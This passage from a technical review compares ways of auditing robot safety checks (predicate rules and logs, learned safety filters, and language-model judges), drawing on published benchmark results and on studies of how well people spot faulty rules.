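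Written rules also let a reader find mistakes without running a robot or a simulator. One of SENTINEL's published rules requires a saucepan to be on the stove in the step after the stove is turned on, and another requires a coffee pot to be there. If both rules applied in the same kitchen, a robot could turn on the stove only if the saucepan and the coffee pot were both on it by the next step.

In SENTINEL, "on every path" covers only the paths the researchers sampled, not everything the robot might do. The facts come from the simulator, so the spill with the wrongly labelled cup couldn't occur there. Zhan and colleagues say the framework doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. They didn't run a model judge on the same plans, so their results don't show how often the two methods would disagree.

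The evaluation included planners that work from images, but only at the trajectory level, because such models don't usually produce formulas or symbolic plans that software could check. The safest of these planners had a safety rate of 77.3% but completed only 30.5% of its tasks. On long tasks, this model was safe in 87.6% of runs and successful in 4.8%, which suggests that it often avoided violations by getting little done.

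### A filter with no separate rule

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* describes a filter that uses learned models instead of explicit predicates. The filter receives two camera images, the robot's joint readings and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". A pretrained robot model turns these inputs into 2,048 numbers. A second network uses those numbers and the proposed action to predict the lowest future safety margin. If the prediction is too low, the filter searches for a safer action close to the original.

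The researchers considered using a VLM to label the training images as safe or unsafe, and tested eleven models on 250 images with a violation and 250 without. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations and correctly labeled 95.2% of the safe images. Two others labeled every image safe, so they scored 50% accuracy without detecting any violations. The researchers therefore trained the filter on exact distances from the simulator.

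Such a filter has no written rule to read, so an auditor can learn about it only by experiment. To find out whether it responds to the named object or avoids everything, the researchers placed two objects in a scene and named one. The robot hit the named object in 26% of runs when its ordinary controller headed for that object, and hit the other object in 74% of runs when the controller headed for that one. In a wiping task, the figures were 38% and 56%. The sentence naming the object clearly has an effect, though a weaker one in the wiping task.

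Other tests examined which cues the filter uses to identify an object. When the instruction named the right colour but the wrong shape, the filter led the robot to the correct blocks in 64% of runs. It did so in 62% of runs when two objects had the same colour and differed only in shape. The filter seems to use both colour and shape. With an explicit rule, an engineer could see which attributes are used by reading the formula.

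To find which part had failed, the researchers trained another filter that received the true object positions and an explicit code for the constraint. In the pick-up task, both versions had collisions in 46% of runs. In the wiping task, the version with cameras had collisions in 72% of runs and the version with true positions in 48%. Poor perception therefore probably explains some of the collisions in wiping but few of those in picking up. These are averages over 50 scenes, so an auditor can't use them to determine what went wrong in a particular collision.

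A user can change the rule by typing a different sentence, but retraining the shared network to improve one rule could alter how it handles the others. The researchers also trained a separate filter for each object, which avoids this problem but requires another round of training for each new rule. Given true positions, the separate filters had a collision rate of 18% in the wiping task, compared with 48% for the shared one, but the two were nearly equal when picking up objects.

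### A language model that reads the graph

An intermediate design keeps the scene graph but replaces the formulas with a language model. *Don't forget to put the milk back!*, by Mullen, Goyal and colleagues, is an early example. It introduces SafetyDetect, a set of 1,000 simulated home scenes containing hazards such as spills, lit candles and medicine on the floor. Software turns each scene graph into short lines such as "medication INSIDE livingroom ON floor", and GPT-4 classifies each line as normal, unsafe, unsanitary or unsafe for children.

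| What the language model received | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| A list of objects to classify | 12.4% |
| A description of the scene to classify | 21.5% |
| Graph relations, with a request to pick out hazards | 38.8% |
| Graph relations to classify one by one | 94.0% |
| The same, with reasons in the examples | 96.0% |

The graph and the narrow question both made a large difference. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for laboratory hazards. VLMs generally did better with a scene graph as text than with images alone, and asking a model to write out the scene's structure before judging it also helped.

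An auditor can trace each verdict to one line. If GPT-4 calls a knife on a table normal in a home with children, anyone can test that line again with "counter" in place of "table". The reasons GPT-4 gives are less useful than they look. The prompt's examples put the label before the reason, and a language model writes its text in order, so a reason in that position can't have influenced the label. Mullen and colleagues found that the reasons agreed with common sense, which makes them plausible but doesn't show that they determined the labels.

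The graph also limits what the model can judge. It recorded a box in a doorway only as "on the floor", which left out the tripping hazard. In the running example, the graph would show that the cup and the laptop are both on the table, but not how far apart they are. On a real wheeled robot, detection fell to 89.1% over 20 simple trials, and the software that built the graph often missed spills. The researchers could attribute those misses to perception instead of to GPT-4 because they had a record of the graph.

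### When a model supplies the facts and the rules

*HomeGuard* (2026) argues against symbolic safety systems because descriptions of real scenes are unreliable, objects can interact in too many ways, and writing predicates by hand is impractical. The first problem is the most serious for auditing. The value of a predicate such as "contains liquid" often comes from the same kind of VLM that would serve as the judge, and even the best model in the earlier test of spatial relations got only about 24 of 42 right per image. An auditor can inspect the formula, but the step most likely to fail, labeling the scene, may be as opaque as a model judge.

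Before each action in *RoboSafe* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the visible objects with their states and materials, and the system retrieves three similar cases from memory. The model reasons about the danger in words and then writes predicates as Python code, which an ordinary interpreter runs. Separate predicates cover timing, such as requiring the robot to turn the stove off within two steps of turning it on.

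The researchers tested this on three simulated planners. The table averages the results and includes two of the alternatives they tried. A refusal counts in the first column only if the system also gave the right reason.

| Safeguard | Dangerous tasks refused for the right reason | Dangerous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| Fixed handwritten rules | 25.3% | 66.2% | 91.2% |
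| Model judge | 86.7% | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| *RoboSafe* | 89.9% | 4.8% | 89.0% |

The judge identified the right hazard almost as often as *RoboSafe* did, but it also stopped about three quarters of the safe tasks. A judge that flags nearly every task will often give the correct reason when a scene is dangerous, so its results on dangerous tasks overstate the quality of its explanations.

*RoboSafe*'s predicates are only partly auditable, and its good results are about safety rather than auditing. A reader can inspect a condition such as "the held object is not a knife, fork or hammer", notice that scissors are missing, and run the code again. But the model writes new conditions for each action, so two similar scenes may get different rules, and an engineer can't correct a single rule for cups. The system also adds new predicates to its memory if their code runs without an error, even though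 the conditions could still be wrong.

Even so, moving the opaque step can make it easier to measure. Suppose a tester stages 100 violations of the cup rule and a checker misses 30. In the logs for those 30, the cup's contents might be wrong in 21 cases, the gap wrong in six and the laptop missing in three. The engineer would then know to improve how the checker identifies the contents first, and could measure progress with a few hundred photographs of full and empty cups. A model judge that missed the same 30 would have the same miss rate, but the tester would need further experiments to learn what to fix. Testing each part separately doesn't replace testing the whole checker, because errors can occur together.

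### Clean logs and missing rules

An auditor who reads only the log could approve a robot that breaks the rule every day. The log from the spill contained no warning, because every entry had a value, the values were consistent, and the formula gave the right answer for them. If the laptop had been missing from the graph, the log wouldn't even have contained a wrong entry.

The log at least contains definite statements that someone can check. "Contains liquid: false" is right or wrong about a particular cup at a particular time, whereas "enough room around the laptop" is partly a matter of opinion. Checking requires evidence from outside the log, such as stored images or the weight measured in the gripper. An auditor can't find missing objects by reading the graph alone, so they have to start from the image and check that each object in it appears in the graph.

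The rule itself may also be wrong. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, translate written laboratory rules into a form with six fields. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, those fields are:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
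| Severity | High |
| Response | Block the action |

Each accepted rule becomes its own monitor, and the system logs every violation and intervention. An auditor can trace a blocked action to one monitor, one set of fields and one sentence in a manual. An engineer can then change "block" to another response for that rule alone.

The weak point is the translation from the manual. On rules from sources held out of training, the condition exactly matched the experts' version in only 23.1% of cases, although some of the others may have been close enough to work. Simulated runs with the resulting monitors still had unsafe events 23.8% of the time. The paper compares this with 39.5% for monitors from the same language model before training, not with the rate for a robot without monitors. The system also rejects rules that it can't turn into a working monitor, which leaves them unmonitored, so an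 auditor should read the list of rejected rules as well as the log.

Hazards that no rule covers are the hardest to audit in a predicate system, because they produce neither a violation nor a rejected rule. The earlier comparison of kitchen rules with benchmark hazards showed how large such gaps can be. A model judge has an advantage here because it can flag hazards without a list of what to look for. In SafetyDetect, GPT-4 flagged hazards that nobody had deliberately placed, including odd stacks of objects that the simulator's designers had used to build furniture and other items, though those stacks were only modelling tricks. The researchers didn't measure the false alarm rate, so it isn't clear how much work it would take a person to sort the real hazards from the rest.

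A model judge can therefore propose rules without making the final decision. Wu, Liu and colleagues built a growing rule library in which a VLM inspector recovered nearly all the relevant rules missing from its input. The inspector also made the correct pass-or-fail decision on 90.0% to 97.7% of 390 test cases, depending on the model. If a person wrote each accepted proposal as a formula, later checks would no longer depend on the inspector's output.

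Their system has no person in that role, and the inspector continues to learn from its corrections while the robot is in use, so the same plan might pass on Monday and fail on Friday. To reproduce Monday's verdict, an auditor would need Monday's rule list and a saved copy of the inspector's weights from that day.

### How well people find the faults

These arguments all assume that people can use what a predicate system records. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested a related assumption by asking 62 people whether a signal temporal logic formula would guarantee that a team of robots won a simple game of capture the flag. The robots had to avoid opponents, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants could answer that the formula was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a plan that loses.

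Participants judged the formulas correctly 45% of the time on average. Half the formulas were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve formulas, and did worst on those that allowed the robots to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Those with more experience of formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were also prone to overconfidence. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no detectable difference.

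This is a reason to doubt that someone can confirm the cup rule prevents spills just by reading it. Finding that Near alone allows a cup high above the keyboard took several worked examples, and the participants faced the same kind of question. Reading an incident log is simpler, since the auditor compares single entries with known facts. Siu and colleagues didn't test log reading, and they had no group working with a model judge.

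They also reviewed 25 papers that had claimed temporal logic was interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

In *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agent* (2025), 15 people who knew the true cause of each robot failure chose the explanation that matched it better. They preferred explanations that GPT-4o had written from differences between scene graphs to those it had written from captions, lists of objects or image comparisons. This suggests that a graph contains useful evidence about causes. The study didn't test whether people could have found the cause themselves, and the comparison covered only failures that every method had detected.

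*PerceptTwin* (2026) tested whether a simulated copy of a scene, built from a *ConceptGraphs* map, helped people predict whether a robot's plan would succeed. The copy helped more with plans that conflicted with the robot's limits, such as a one-armed robot trying to open something while holding an object. The researchers suspect that people read "pick up" as something a person with two hands would do. If so, readable predicate names can also mislead an auditor, who may assume that "near" or "sealed" in a log has its everyday meaning rather than the one defined in the code.

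No published study appears to have compared how well people find faults using predicate logs and using model judges' explanations. VIRF's comparison with a committee of models, for example, counted unsafe plans. Researchers could test this directly by planting known errors in a set of incidents, such as a wrong attribute, a missing laptop or a badly written rule. Half the participants would receive the predicate log and images, and the other half would receive the judge's verdict, explanation and images. The researchers could then measure how often each group found the error, how long it took, and whether the proposed correction worked on new cases. Some incidents should contain no error, because Siu and colleagues' participants were strongly inclined to approve what they read.
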